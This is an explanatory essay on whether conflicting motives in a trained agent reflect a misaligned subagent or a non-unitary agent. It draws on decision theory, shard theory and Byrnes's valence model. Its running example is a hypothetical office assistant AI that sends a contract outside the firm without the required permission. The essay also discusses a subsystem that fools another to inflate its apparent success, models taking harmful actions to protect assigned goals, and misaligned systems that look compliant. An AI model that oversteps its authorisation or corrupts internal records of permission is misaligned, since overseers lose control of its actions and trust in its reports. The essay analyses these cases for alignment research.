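# Conflicting motivations inside one agent: a misaligned part, or an agent without a single goal?

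## What it means for an agent's motivations to conflict

In decision theory, an agent is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person but sometimes an organisation or a machine. Theories of rational choice normally assume that an agent has one set of preferences that a single scale of value can represent. People do not obviously fit that assumption. Someone may want both to finish some work tonight and to sleep, and may choose differently on different nights. Trained neural networks raise the same difficulty, because training can reward several kinds of behaviour that later call for different actions. Such a conflict may mean that one part of the agent is working against the rest, or only that the agent has no single goal.

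### An office assistant that did not ask

Suppose a firm uses an AI system as an office assistant, which its developer trained by *reinforcement learning*. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, describes the loop this method relies on. The agent takes an action, the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward, and the cycle repeats. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent to make well-rewarded actions more likely. The assistant was rewarded for finishing tasks and for asking permission before it sent anything outside the firm. For months it did both. Then, while the office manager was out, it sent a renewed contract to a supplier without asking.

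Perhaps one part of the system corrupted the decision. Suppose something in the network keeps track of whether permission exists, and something else pushes towards finishing tasks. If the push towards finishing altered the record of permission, the network carried on as though the manager had already agreed, without really weighing the two concerns. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Demski and Garrabrant worked, has published a sketch of an agent with this weakness. An epistemic subsystem forms beliefs, and an instrumental subsystem uses those beliefs to track how well it is doing. Once the instrumental subsystem becomes much more capable than the epistemic one, it may raise its apparent success by fooling it. MIRI concedes that real systems are unlikely to split into such discrete agents. The sketch is an example of *defection*, in which a part advances its own goal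 by breaking or corrupting the arrangement through which the parts decide together. A *subagent* is a part that one can usefully describe as pursuing a goal.

Or the assistant has two goals and no fixed ranking of them. Finishing and asking both matter to its choices, and small features of the situation, such as a deadline in the first line of the request, settle which prevails. On Monday it might have sent the same contract to the manager first. Such an agent is *non-unitary*, meaning that no single utility function over the outcomes of interest describes its choices well. Some researchers call the learned, context-triggered influences behind such choices *shards*. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) studies a similar choice in language models that can keep an assigned goal only by doing something harmful. The paper calls this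 a goal-harm conflict and treats it as a choice between preserving the goal and avoiding the harm, without assuming that one part of the model has subverted another. It also examines whether a preference shown in a one-token answer carries over to open-ended responses, a reasonable concern for any agent whose ranking might shift with the setting.

The assistant may also have no conflicting motivations. Language models usually choose each piece of text by sampling from a probability distribution, so an assistant could ask nineteen times and, by chance, send on the twentieth without asking. It could have mistaken the supplier's address for an internal one. Or the manager may have said that morning that renewals on unchanged terms could be sent without asking, in which case the assistant acted sensibly. A log that records only Friday's action is consistent with all these explanations.

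### What one set of preferences requires

The phrase "no fixed ranking" describes an agent's preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains a preference, roughly, as taking one option to be more desirable or choice-worthy than another. The assistant, for example, may prefer a finished report to half a report. A ≽ B means that the agent considers A at least as good as B. The agent strictly prefers A when A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not. It is *indifferent* when both hold, as most people are between two identical pens. When neither holds, the agent has *no preference*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* gives the example of a person who cannot say whether she would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda extinct.

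Indifference and the absence of a preference look alike from outside, but a small bonus affects them differently. A buyer who is indifferent between the pens will take whichever one comes with a penny. A penny would rarely settle the choice for someone hesitating between the pyramids and the panda.

Preferences are *complete* when every pair of options satisfies A ≽ B or B ≽ A, as with an investor who can rank any two portfolios. The requirement seems much less natural for options that differ in kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of comparing two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty, and reports that many philosophers do not think rationality requires an agent to be able to do so. Some economists identify preferences with choices, and on their view preferences are automatically complete, because an agent that must act always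 chooses something. The office assistant, for example, either sends the contract or asks. If its preferences are just those choices, it cannot have two unranked goals. It can have them only if preferences are something behind the choices that helps to explain them.

A ranking can also be missing for different reasons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences, some gaps in an agent's ranking can be resolved in exactly one way, which more knowledge or reflection would reveal. Others can be resolved in several ways, with nothing to determine which the agent will reach, and some can't be resolved at all. So an assistant that seems to lack a ranking may have one that nobody has found yet.

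Preferences are *transitive* when A ≽ B and B ≽ C together imply A ≽ C. For example, someone with transitive preferences who rates tea at least as highly as coffee, and coffee at least as highly as water, also rates tea at least as highly as water. Someone who judges by several standards can violate this condition. The same entry describes a buyer comparing three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a blue and a green ball. She prefers box 1 to box 2 because its red ball is nicer, box 2 to box 3 because of the green ball, and box 3 to box 1 because of the blue one. Her preferences form a cycle, though each comparison is reasonable on its own and no part of her is at fault.

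A *utility function* assigns a number to each outcome so that the agent always prefers the outcome with the higher number. If Cardiff gets 3, Bangkok 2 and Amsterdam 1, the numbers represent a traveller who likes the three cities in that order. For a finite set of options, such a function exists exactly when the preferences are complete and transitive. But numbers that record only an order are not enough to determine choices between gambles. An even chance of 2 or 4 averages 3, so it beats an even chance of 0 or 5, which averages 2.5. Changing the 5 to 10 keeps the outcomes in the same order but raises the second gamble's average to 5, so the second gamble now beats the first.

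Decision theorists use lotteries to measure how much more an agent values one option than another, as well as which it prefers. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1, and the traveller is indifferent between a holiday in Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok has a utility of 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4. This is the lottery's *expected utility*, the sum of each prize's utility multiplied by its probability. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that if an agent's preferences over lotteries are complete and transitive and meet some further conditions, one can represent the agent as maximising expected utility. The theorem concerns the pattern of preferences, however many mechanisms produce it, so a network with many competing parts could in principle meet its conditions.

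Two more terms describe how an agent or its parts can do badly or well. A *dominated strategy* is a course of action that is worse, by the agent's own preferences, than another available one. The encyclopedia's example is a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay ten cents for any swap she prefers. Starting with A, she pays to swap it for C, then for B, then for A again, and ends up with her original stamp and thirty cents less. Coherence arguments are attempts to extend this kind of lesson to every agent that does not maximise expected utility. A *Pareto improvement* is a change that makes at least one part better off and none worse off. If the office assistant prepared the contract in full and left it waiting for a single click from the manager, the work would finish sooner and the manager would still be asked.

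### Outer, inner and subsystem failures

A trained system can also go wrong without internal conflict, and the AI safety literature has separate names for the different ways this can happen. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes outer from inner alignment. Demski and Garrabrant use "subsystem alignment" for the problem of building one unified agent whose subsystems do not work against it or each other. These three terms come from two vocabularies that do not quite match.

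In an outer failure, the training objective differs from what the designers intended. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes a delivery company that offers its drivers a bonus for delivering every parcel within the day, but counts a parcel as delivered when the driver scans its barcode at the address. A driver can scan each barcode, keep the goods and still earn the bonus. His motivations need not conflict, because the company measured the wrong thing. Likewise, a developer who rewarded the office assistant for every request marked "done" might get a system whose only goal is to mark requests "done".

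In an inner failure, the objective is sound but the system learns a different goal. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which every door happens to be red. The reward is 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, but the goal "reach something red" would have earned the same reward during training. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent may competently navigate to the red objects. This agent, too, has a single goal, though the wrong one, so its motivations don't conflict.

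The office assistant might have the same trouble. Perhaps it learned only to finish tasks, and asked permission because in training the manager sent back unapproved work, which delayed completion. On Friday nobody was there to send work back. To an observer, the goal of finishing would seem to override a goal of asking permission, although on this account the assistant had only the first goal.

Hubinger and colleagues define inner alignment more narrowly, for a learned model that itself searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. They call such a model a mesa-optimizer, and they warn that the term refers to the whole network, not to a subsystem or subagent. MIRI nevertheless lists mesa-optimizers among the problems of subsystem alignment. The disagreement is mostly about where the agent ends. If the agent includes the search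 process that found the network, then the network is one of its parts, and a wrong goal in the network is a subsystem failure. If the agent is only the trained network, the same fault is an inner alignment failure in an undivided agent. For the office assistant, the network is the natural boundary, since it is what acted on Friday.

In a subsystem failure, the parts of a system work against each other, or one part pursues something the whole was not meant to pursue. Chin and colleagues describe two managers at one company, one who keeps dismissing staff to cut costs and another who keeps hiring to raise output. Each serves a real goal of the company, but the result is needless turnover. This can happen even when the company's objective is right and both managers have learned it correctly. Demski and Garrabrant describe a more dangerous version, in which an agent that wants to save the world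 sets up a sub-agent that only tries to make money. The sub-agent might then suggest plans that look merely profitable but would destroy the world to make more money.

An agent with conflicting motivations can still behave well. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) observe in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* that people routinely have conflicting drives and still act coherently. They model each subagent as a probability distribution over outcomes and look for ways to combine several subagents so that each expects to do at least as well under the joint distribution as under its own. This is close to a Pareto improvement. The office assistant's months of good service could have come from such a combination, in which its drive to finish tasks kept the work prompt and its drive to ask for approval kept the work authorised.

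*Large Language Model Alignment* (2023), a survey, warns that classifying particular failures as "outer" or "inner" can be hard and inconsistent in practice, because a flaw of one kind can set off the other. A subsystem failure can also occur alongside either kind. Hubinger and colleagues compare training to biological evolution, which selected humans for reproductive fitness but produced people who sometimes decide not to have children. A person may make that decision wholeheartedly or after years of being torn, and although both decisions are equally at odds with reproductive fitness, only the torn person has conflicting motivations.

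### Why the diagnosis matters

The remedy depends on why the agent acted as it did. If part of it is defecting, the developer has to find whatever altered the record of permission and retrain it, remove it or cut it off from the record. An agent with several goals may need a better decision rule, such as a fixed requirement to ask before anything leaves the firm, or no change if the mixture serves the firm well enough. If the action was due to chance, the remedy is less randomness in the sampling, and if it was due to ignorance, the agent needs better information. If the manager really had given permission that morning, the complaint is mistaken and the agent needs no correction.

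Mistaking either case for the other causes problems. If the assistant merely had two unranked goals, but the developer treats the push towards finishing as a misaligned part and trains it away, the assistant could end up asking about everything and completing little. If a part did corrupt the record, but the developer responds by giving more weight to permission, the assistant still sends the contract because the record still shows that it has permission.

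MIRI generally advises aiming for a unified system that does not work at cross purposes to itself, partly because an arrangement between parts may fail once one of them becomes much more capable than the others. Chin and colleagues give reasons not to take this too far. Control can fail in a lower-level system without compromising higher goals, as when a company sends a replacement truck, and near-perfect alignment between parts can reduce the adaptability a system needs when something unexpected happens. Their point applies more to plural goals than to defection, because a part that falsifies what the rest of the system relies on adds little useful variety.

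No agreed test tells these cases apart. Jan Kulveit argues in *Hierarchical Agency* that, as far as he knows, AI safety lacks a good mathematical formalism for agents composed of other agents. Lee and colleagues offer what they believe is the first rigorous formalism for subagents in neural probability models. It can show whether given subagents would all gain from a given combination, but not which subagents, if any, a particular office assistant contains. Good behaviour does not settle the question either. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that a system with misaligned internal objectives may look compliant because compliance is useful to it, and that behavioural success becomes weaker evidence of alignment as systems grow more capable. The paper describes its own attempt to look beyond behaviour as a first step.

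## Deciding whether there are separate parts

To say whether the office assistant has parts, we need an account of what a part would be and how training could produce one. Shard theory offers such an account. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed it in 2022 as a theory of human values, and its supporters also apply it to trained networks. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives the theory's central claim that human values are shards, which are influences on decisions that past rewards formed and that particular contexts trigger.

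### How reward builds a shard

The theory rests on three assumptions about the brain. First, most of its circuits start out more or less random and acquire their content through learning. Second, the brain does self-supervised learning, predicting its own incoming signals, such as what lies at the edge of vision, and adjusting when it is wrong. Third, it does reinforcement learning, in which simple inborn circuits respond to things like sugar on the tongue by strengthening whatever the brain was just doing. Pope qualified the first assumption in a 2023 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research. He said that the genome specifies how the cortex is structured at birth, but that this specification contains little information about behaviour. He added that the genome also specifies some behavioural circuits exactly.

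Pope and Turner's main example is a baby who likes juice. At first the baby moves almost at random, until by luck it gets a juice pouch to its mouth and the sugar sets off its inborn reward circuit. The circuit can't detect which movement or thought led to the juice, so it must rely on a crude rule. David Udell's *Shard Theory* (2022) suggests a rule simple enough that a primitive brain region could run it: strengthen everything active in the last 30 seconds that wasn't already active just before. This strengthens the baby's tendency to reach for a pouch it can see. It also strengthens any twitch that occurred at the time, but the twitch won't reliably come before the next drink, and Udell expects such accidents to survive at most as tics.

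So far the baby has only a reflex, in which the sight of a pouch triggers a reach. But reflexes can link up. If crying brings an adult with a pouch, the next drink strengthens the crying as well as the reaching. Meanwhile, self-supervised learning is giving the baby a *world model*, an internal picture of where things are and what leads to what. In *shard theory is it true for humans*'s version of the example, the baby learns to model where the pouch might be and to move around to find it. By then the baby has a juice-shard, which steers towards juice as the world model represents it, and no longer towards a particular sight or the reward itself. CHAI's summary has a similar example about friendship, in which a friend's smile is rewarding and so strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to tell a joke.

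Several shards may be active at once, but the baby has only one body. Pope and Turner describe the juice-shard as *bidding* for plans that involve juice while other shards bid for other plans, a metaphor for each shard's learned influence on planning. By default, shards do no planning of their own. The juice-shard does whatever has made juice-drinking plans more likely in the past, such as bringing a memory of juice to mind. If the baby has never pictured the pouch at a moment when doing so helped, the shard is no more likely to produce that picture than any other.

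Values may also act before any bidding starts. In the AXRP interview, Pope says that people's values shape both which plans they think of and how they compare them. Someone whose mother is trapped in a burning building thinks first of firefighters bringing her out, and probably not of an explosion that throws her body clear. Similarly, months of training might have made the office assistant seldom think of the plan "send it without asking", however it would score that plan.

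### Bids in the office assistant

Suppose the assistant has a finishing shard and a permission shard. On Friday it can send the contract at once (rush), prepare it and ask the manager (ask), or leave it alone (stop). The numbers below are illustrative. Each total is the sum of the two shards' bids, each multiplied by how active its shard is.

| | Rush | Ask | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishing shard's bid | 10 | 6 | 0 |
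| Permission shard's bid | 0 | 8 | 9 |
| Total with activations of 0.8 and 0.2 | 8 | 6.4 | 1.8 |
| Total with activations of 0.3 and 0.7 | 3 | 7.4 | 6.3 |

If the request opens with a deadline, the finishing shard might have an activation of 0.8 and the permission shard 0.2. Asking then scores 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 8 = 6.4 and rushing scores 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the assistant rushes. If the request opens with the supplier's name, the activations might be 0.3 and 0.7, and the assistant asks. If the finishing shard's activation is *a* and the permission shard's is 1 − *a*, the totals are 10*a* for rushing, 8 − 2*a* for asking and 9 − 9*a* for stopping. The assistant stops when *a* is below 1/7, asks when it is between 1/7 and 2/3, and rushes when it is above 2/3.

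If the activations never change, the assistant has a single utility function despite its two shards. With activations of 0.8 and 0.2, that function gives 8 to rushing, 6.4 to asking and 1.8 to stopping. Udell likewise says that shards are not an alternative to utility functions. He thinks of each shard as one term in a compressed version of a full utility function, which would be too big for a brain to hold.

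When the activations depend on the context, a single function may no longer be enough. The assistant prefers rushing to asking after one opening line but has the opposite preference after the other, and no single pair of numbers for those two outcomes can represent both preferences. Counting "rush after a deadline in the first line" as a separate outcome with its own number would solve this, but the same method could fit any behaviour, so it explains very little. It is reasonable only if the outcomes differ, for instance because the deadline means a late contract would cost the firm money. In the example, only the wording changes.

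Smaller changes in activation can be harder to detect because they may not change how the assistant ranks its options. At both 0.7 and 0.9, it ranks rushing first, asking second and stopping last. Suppose it is also offered a gamble with an 80 per cent chance of rushing and a 20 per cent chance of stopping. At 0.9 it takes the gamble, which scores 7.38 against 6.2 for asking. At 0.7 it asks, because asking scores 6.6 and the gamble 6.14. No single expected-utility function fits both choices, even though the ranking is the same in both contexts.

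All of this assumes that bids are added together. Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher who wrote a critical appraisal of shard theory, says that as far as he can tell, the theory makes no specific claims about the form of the bids, their weights or how they combine. Stephan Guyenet describes a different rule in the lamprey, a fish. Separate regions of its brain bid for actions such as fleeing or mating, and a structure called the striatum lets only the strongest bid through. Under that rule, with activations of 0.3 and 0.7, the strongest single bid would be the permission shard's 6.3 for stopping, so the assistant would stop even though asking has the higher total. The same two shards could therefore produce different behaviour depending on how their bids are combined.

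### One valuer with several drives

Steven Byrnes, who studies how an AI built like a brain might work, offers a rival description in *Valence & Normativity* (2023). He proposes that one part of the brain produces a thought and another assigns it a single number, its *valence*. If the thought is a plan and the number is positive, the person will probably carry it out. If the number is negative, the brain drops the thought and tries another. These numbers are ultimately based on inborn drives such as hunger. There may be hundreds or thousands of learned predictors, for sweetness, tears and so on, but their outputs go to inborn circuitry that produces one overall assessment.

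Byrnes's main argument is that the brain must weigh competing considerations against each other, because a person deciding between the couch and the gym will end up doing one of them. He says that a single signal is one way to do this and that he hasn't heard another that makes sense to him. He suspects that even a bacterium that seeks food and avoids toxins combines both into one measure of how well it is doing, though he says this is speculation. Alternating between two pursuits is not evidence of separate parts, because an agent with a single signal can do it too. If its reward is log(eating) + log(social status), each further meal adds less than the one before, so the agent will almost certainly spend time on both.

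A single valuer can also reverse its choices. In Byrnes's example, the thought "I will go to the gym, thus following through on my New Year's Resolution" may have a positive valence, and the thought "I will go to the loud and cold and smelly gym" a negative one. He models valence as a roughly linear function of the pieces of a thought, so attending to different pieces changes the total valence.

The two descriptions are close on this point, because each total in the office assistant's table is a single number. They differ over what the context changes. For Byrnes, a deadline in the first line changes the thought, so the assistant considers "finish this before the deadline" rather than "send this without permission". If the thought did not change, its value should stay roughly the same. On the shard account, the deadline can change how much each shard counts even when the plan being considered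 stays the same.

That suggests an experiment on a network like the office assistant. Researchers would hold its internal representation of the plan fixed and vary the opening line. If a single internal quantity took in every consideration and predicted the choice in every context, that would favour Byrnes's description. Shards would be favoured if there were several quantities, each affecting the choice only in its own contexts, and researchers could remove any one without disturbing the others. The network's choices alone would not be enough to distinguish the two accounts, since both allow for reversals.

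How the assistant learns is also evidence of whether it has separate parts. If reward strengthens only the computations active at the time, rewarding the assistant for asking about contracts should mainly affect requests that resemble contracts. If there is one valuer, the idea of asking could gain value in any plan that includes it. This difference is less clear in people. *shard theory is it true for humans* finds that the theory's emphasis on context resembles known kinds of learning such as conditioning, but that the theory leaves out top-down influences that may make value-learning in the brain less local.

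Byrnes also cites an experiment in which an animal short of salt wants something it has learned to avoid. He explains this as an inborn circuit overriding the learned estimate. The result is hard to explain if values come only from past reward, but less so if some behavioural circuits are inborn, as Pope allows. A network has no body to run short of salt, so the experiment is little evidence about whether the office assistant has shards.

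Which description is right affects how a developer would repair the assistant. Byrnes warns against picturing the brain's learned and inborn systems as two competing agents, and compares them to two gears in one machine. If the assistant works like that, there may be no finishing part to remove, and its developer would look for whatever brought the wrong version of the plan to mind.

### How sharply the parts divide

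Even if an agent has shards, it may not be possible to count them. Pope gives the example of a small three-layer network trained by reinforcement learning. It can be described as one agent with three layers or as three agents that pass messages to one another, and the training process is the same either way. Calling a layer an agent therefore doesn't show that it is a separate part in any interesting sense.

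The boundary starts to matter if the layers specialise. Pope imagines a training process that rewards manipulating people, solving maths problems and helping people. Each layer can handle only one of these tasks, and each reward changes only the layer responsible. Since a layer can acquire values only through changes to its own parameters, the layer for helping people would never come to value maths. Pope would then describe the system's behaviour as a consensus among components with quite different values.

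In real networks, rewards overlap, and training gives credit to many parts of the network at once. Pope therefore thinks of a trained network as something like a continuous distribution over possible internal agents, with shards as its dense regions. On this view, the assistant may have no exact number of parts, just as a range may have no exact number of hills. A region that mostly promotes finishing can still differ clearly from one that mostly promotes asking. The numerical example simplifies this by giving each region a fixed list of bids.

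### When a part is a subagent

A part can be real without being an agent. Jan Kulveit, whose work on agents made of other agents came up earlier, thinks shards are basically what he had already called "agenty subparts", a term close to "subagents". Describing a part of the assistant as an agent, for example by saying "it wants the task finished", is useful if the description replaces a long list of triggers and responses and predicts new cases just as well.

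The writing on shards contains more specific signs of a separate part, although no author combines them into a test. Chan describes an agentic shard as one that strategically pursues a specific goal in all contexts, and notes that shards by default do no planning or search. Udell describes large shards that have rich world models and act to keep rival shards weak. Together, these descriptions suggest asking whether a part pursues the same outcome across contexts, plans, models the other parts, and acts to keep its own influence.

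The table applies the questions to three things the office assistant might contain. The reflex sends a receipt whenever a message includes the word "invoice". The shard pushes the assistant to finish when a request mentions a deadline. The subagent always aims to finish tasks, and it treats the permission shard as an obstacle.

| | Reflex | Finishing shard | Planning subagent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same outcome across contexts? | No, it fails if the message says "bill" | Partly, by various routes but only when something activates it | Yes |
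| Plans? | No | No, it influences a shared planner | Yes |
| Models the other parts? | No | Usually not | Yes, it predicts what will activate the permission shard |
| Acts to keep its influence? | No | No, though success may bring more reward | Yes, it avoids work that would strengthen the permission shard |

These are matters of degree, and the first question is the least decisive. A part that is rarely active but plans carefully when it is active is more like the subagent in the table than the reflex. One writer on subagents in human minds replied to Chan that subagents, too, can be inactive most of the time. He had used the term "habitual" subagents for parts that mostly carry out learned strategies. Chan found that odd, since "agent" suggests at least some pursuit of a goal. Much of their disagreement is about what "agent" means.

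The fourth question is easy to misapply. Udell gives the example of someone who dislikes their own egotism and turns down a place at a prestigious law school, even though the income would serve their other goals. He says that the person's other shards are using their present control to stop the egotistical shard from collecting rewards and growing. He gives the same explanation for why most people avoid heroin. But one reader objected that an agent with a single utility function would do the same, because it would be less likely to achieve its present goals if what it wants changed. This is a good objection, and it means that resistance to change in the agent as a whole is not evidence of separate parts. It would be stronger evidence if the egotistical streak itself made the person avoid friends who might talk them out of their egotism, while the rest of the person wanted to see those friends.

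The last two questions matter most for telling a misaligned part from a mixture of motives. A finishing shard that neither models nor protects anything can still prevail on Friday because a deadline activated it. A planning subagent can tamper with the record of permission, though it might also bargain honestly with the other parts. *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* raises the worry that a more agentic shard would eventually take control. That worry concerns how long a division lasts rather than whether there is one now.

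### Objections to shard theory

*Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* argues that shard theory is several related claims that people should judge separately, so it is a mistake to ask whether the whole theory is true. That advice is sensible here because critics have mostly attacked different claims, and the theory raises separate questions: whether rewards create context-dependent influences, whether some of those influences become agents, and whether the theory is right about human brains.

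Kulveit accepts that most of the claims are at least approximately true. But he argues that almost none of the true ones are original, since earlier work on predictive processing and on multi-agent minds had already made them, and that the new ones are usually somewhat confused. He also makes a practical complaint, which still stands, that the new vocabulary makes it harder to find the existing research and harder for outsiders to contribute. The similarity to older ideas can also count in the theory's favour. Another reader noticed how closely bidding resembles the account of the lamprey, and took this as independent support. However, the resemblance supports only the idea of competing influences on action, which Byrnes also accepts as part of his model.

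The psychologist Geoffrey Miller disputes the assumption that the brain learns most of its content from scratch. He cites a 2015 analysis of twin studies, covering 17,804 traits and over 14 million pairs of twins, that found an average *heritability* of 0.49. Heritability is the share of the differences between people that genetic differences account for. Miller puts it at about 40 per cent for political values. He also rejects the argument that genes cannot wire in a fear of death because they contain no information about where the brain will store the idea of death. He replies that genes build hearts and retinas without access to a finished one.

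Defenders reply that a trait can be heritable without being hard-wired. Mathematical ability is heritable, but evolution had little reason to build in mathematics. Genes might instead affect how quickly certain brain regions learn, or how their connections start out. Miller says that his field explains differences between people, not how a trait develops, so his figures do not rule out learned values. But they make it hard to argue that upbringing and experience explain most of the differences in what people value. As for hearts, they form in a predictable place, but a learned idea may not. Miller does not consider his criticisms fatal and imagines a revised version of the theory. His criticisms also apply mainly to people. Chan thinks the theory would lose credibility if it failed as a model of humans, but could still describe AI systems, which start out with less built in.

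Chan's own doubts apply more directly to the office assistant. He isn't convinced that shards are the right level of analysis, and he doesn't know how he would identify one in a neural network or in himself. He also expects broad training to favour systems that aim directly at reward. A system with a narrow set of tasks can do well by pursuing a substitute for reward, as the maze agent did with red objects. As the tasks become more varied, fewer substitutes work on all of them, and training selects against those that fail. An assistant trained on varied tasks might therefore end up with one motive rather than the several that shard theory predicts.

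Byrnes answers that developers do not want their systems to exploit the reward, so they will choose training methods that prevent this, at least where doing so is straightforward. Chan replies that developers must judge the results by some measure, and training will then favour doing well on that measure too. Neither argument shows how many motives a particular system has, but Chan's reasoning suggests that narrow or inconsistent rewards are more likely to produce a divided system than broad and consistent ones.

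Shard theory has no mathematical definition of a shard, which is its most serious gap for anyone trying to diagnose a real system. Chan found neither a precise definition nor a procedure for finding shards, and he urged the theory's supporters to produce at least a toy version. One of its developers later said he had burned out before getting past the introductory material and had not confirmed some of his basic suspicions about real systems.

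In *Operationalizing the definition of a shard* (2025), Jacob Drori proposes a way to identify a shard, which Pope and Turner define as the "contextually activated computations which are downstream of similar historical reinforcement events". He would collect the changes that each reward makes to a network's parameters and train a *sparse autoencoder* on those changes. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild each input from a small number of recurring patterns. Two rewards count as similar if their changes share a pattern, and each pattern is a shard. One change can involve several patterns, which fits Pope's view that shards have no sharp boundaries.

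Drori lists several obstacles. The changes take up a lot of memory, the autoencoder might be too large to train, and a small set of patterns may not be enough to rebuild the changes. Researchers could reduce the first two problems by studying only some of the parameters or by using a compressed autoencoder. He is somewhat encouraged about the third by a 2025 finding by Mukherjee and colleagues that reinforcement learning changes language models sparsely. He ends by suggesting that someone try it, so the definition is still only a proposal.

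If the method worked on the office assistant, it might find one pattern in the changes that followed finished tasks and another in the changes that followed requests for permission. The developer could then remove each pattern in turn. If the assistant's choices changed as the shard account predicts, that would be evidence of separate influences. To call the finishing pattern a subagent, the developer would still have to show that it plans, takes account of the permission pattern and acts to keep its influence over the assistant.

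## Reading the agent's choices

A developer who cannot yet find shards inside the office assistant can still observe its choices. Choices are much easier to collect than changes to parameters, and the developer can set up informative ones instead of waiting for them to arise. A suitable series of offers can distinguish a missing preference from indifference, and a circular set of preferences from a consistent one. It is much less clear that choices can reveal separate parts within the assistant.

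### A slightly better offer

Suppose the firm lets the assistant keep or change its standing procedure for renewals. Under procedure A it sends each contract within an hour without approval, and under procedure B it sends each one the next day with approval. Whichever procedure is in force, the assistant declines to switch to the other. So it doesn't seem to strictly prefer either one, but it could be indifferent between them or not rank them at all.

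The developer then improves A slightly. Under the new version, A+, contracts go out within fifty minutes, still without approval. The assistant gladly switches from A to A+, so it regards the change as an improvement. If it were indifferent between A and B, it should also give up B for A+, just as the buyer takes whichever pen comes with a penny. Keeping B would therefore show that it was not indifferent between A and B.

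Philosophers call this reasoning the small-improvement argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* illustrates it with Joseph Raz's example of a person choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, and a slightly improved legal career still doesn't seem better than the musical one. Raz was writing about value, but R. Duncan Luce had already published a version about preferences in 1958, which he credited to Howard Raiffa.

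The test can mislead if switching takes effort. An indifferent assistant might keep B because saving ten minutes on each contract does not justify the trouble of changing procedures. The developer can check this by offering a change that takes as much effort but is clearly worthwhile, and by making A+ faster still. A small effort of switching should soon stop mattering, whereas a real gap in the ranking may remain even after quite large improvements.

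Even a clean result doesn't explain why the preference is missing. Besides ignorance, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two other explanations. Some philosophers attribute it to vagueness, meaning there may be no fact about whether one option is better or the two are equally good. Ruth Chang holds that the options can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. For the office assistant, ignorance is the easiest of these to test. The developer could tell it how often the manager has rejected a renewal. If it then settles on one procedure, it probably had no preference before because it lacked information, not because it had two goals it could not rank.

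### Going round in a circle

Some agents are willing to swap, but their preferences form a circle. Say the assistant also books couriers, and judges them by price, speed and reliability. It ranks three couriers A, B, C on price; B, C, A on speed; and C, A, B on reliability. Between any two, it prefers the one that ranks higher on two of the criteria. It prefers A to B for price and reliability, B to C for price and speed, and C to A for speed and reliability.

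If changing a booking costs £1, the assistant will lose £3 each time it switches through all three couriers and back to the first, just as the stamp collector lost thirty cents. The cycle comes from the majority rule that combines the criteria. As with the Christmas ornaments, no single criterion causes it.

Kenneth May, a mathematician who had reviewed Kenneth Arrow's 1951 book on collective choice, suspected that an individual's preferences can be circular, as a group's can. In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, May (1954) argued that utility theory cannot even approximately reflect people's preferences in many economic situations, because preferences based on several criteria can be circular. Moscati (2004) describes the experiment behind this claim in *Early Experiments in Consumer Demand Theory*. May asked 62 college students to choose between hypothetical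 marriage partners x, y and z. From best to worst, the partners ranked x, y, z in intelligence; y, z, x in beauty; and z, x, y in wealth. The students saw only two partners at a time and could not say they were indifferent. Seventeen of them, just over 27 per cent, chose x over y, y over z, and z over x.

That percentage is less impressive than it looks. Three choices between pairs can come out in eight ways, two of which are cycles, so students who tossed coins would produce a cycle a quarter of the time. But coins would produce about as many cycles in each direction, and these 17 all went in the direction that a two-out-of-three rule predicts. This also weakens some economists' objection that the cycles arose only because May had ruled out indifference, since indifferent students would have had no reason to favour one direction.

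The sociologist Arnold Rose thought that most apparent cycles were mistakes. He gave 74 students every possible pair from a list of 13 crimes, asked which was more serious, and repeated the exercise two months later. Moscati reports that Rose counted 341 intransitive patterns the first time and 336 the second, and that only three students produced none. But more than 90 per cent of the first set did not recur. Those that did recur involved crimes the students had already rated as very close, and Rose concluded that they had picked between those more or less at random. His list was not designed to set criteria against each other, so his result does not overturn May's. But it does show that a developer should repeat the offers, because a cycle that comes from the assistant's criteria should recur in the same direction.

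When an agent's choices vary over repeated trials, an observer can count it as preferring x to y if it chooses x more than half the time. Andreas Papandreou tested a version of transitivity based on such frequencies, using choices between bundles of tickets for entertainments such as basketball and the symphony. He could not reject it in at least 704 of 810 cases. But frequencies can form a cycle even if the agent is consistent at every moment. If the assistant ranks couriers only by price on a third of days, only by speed on another third and only by reliability on the rest, it could choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each on two days in three. A month's log would then look circular although the assistant had a consistent ranking every day. To check whether the assistant's preferences are circular at any one time, the developer would have to offer all three pairs on the same day and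 in the same context.

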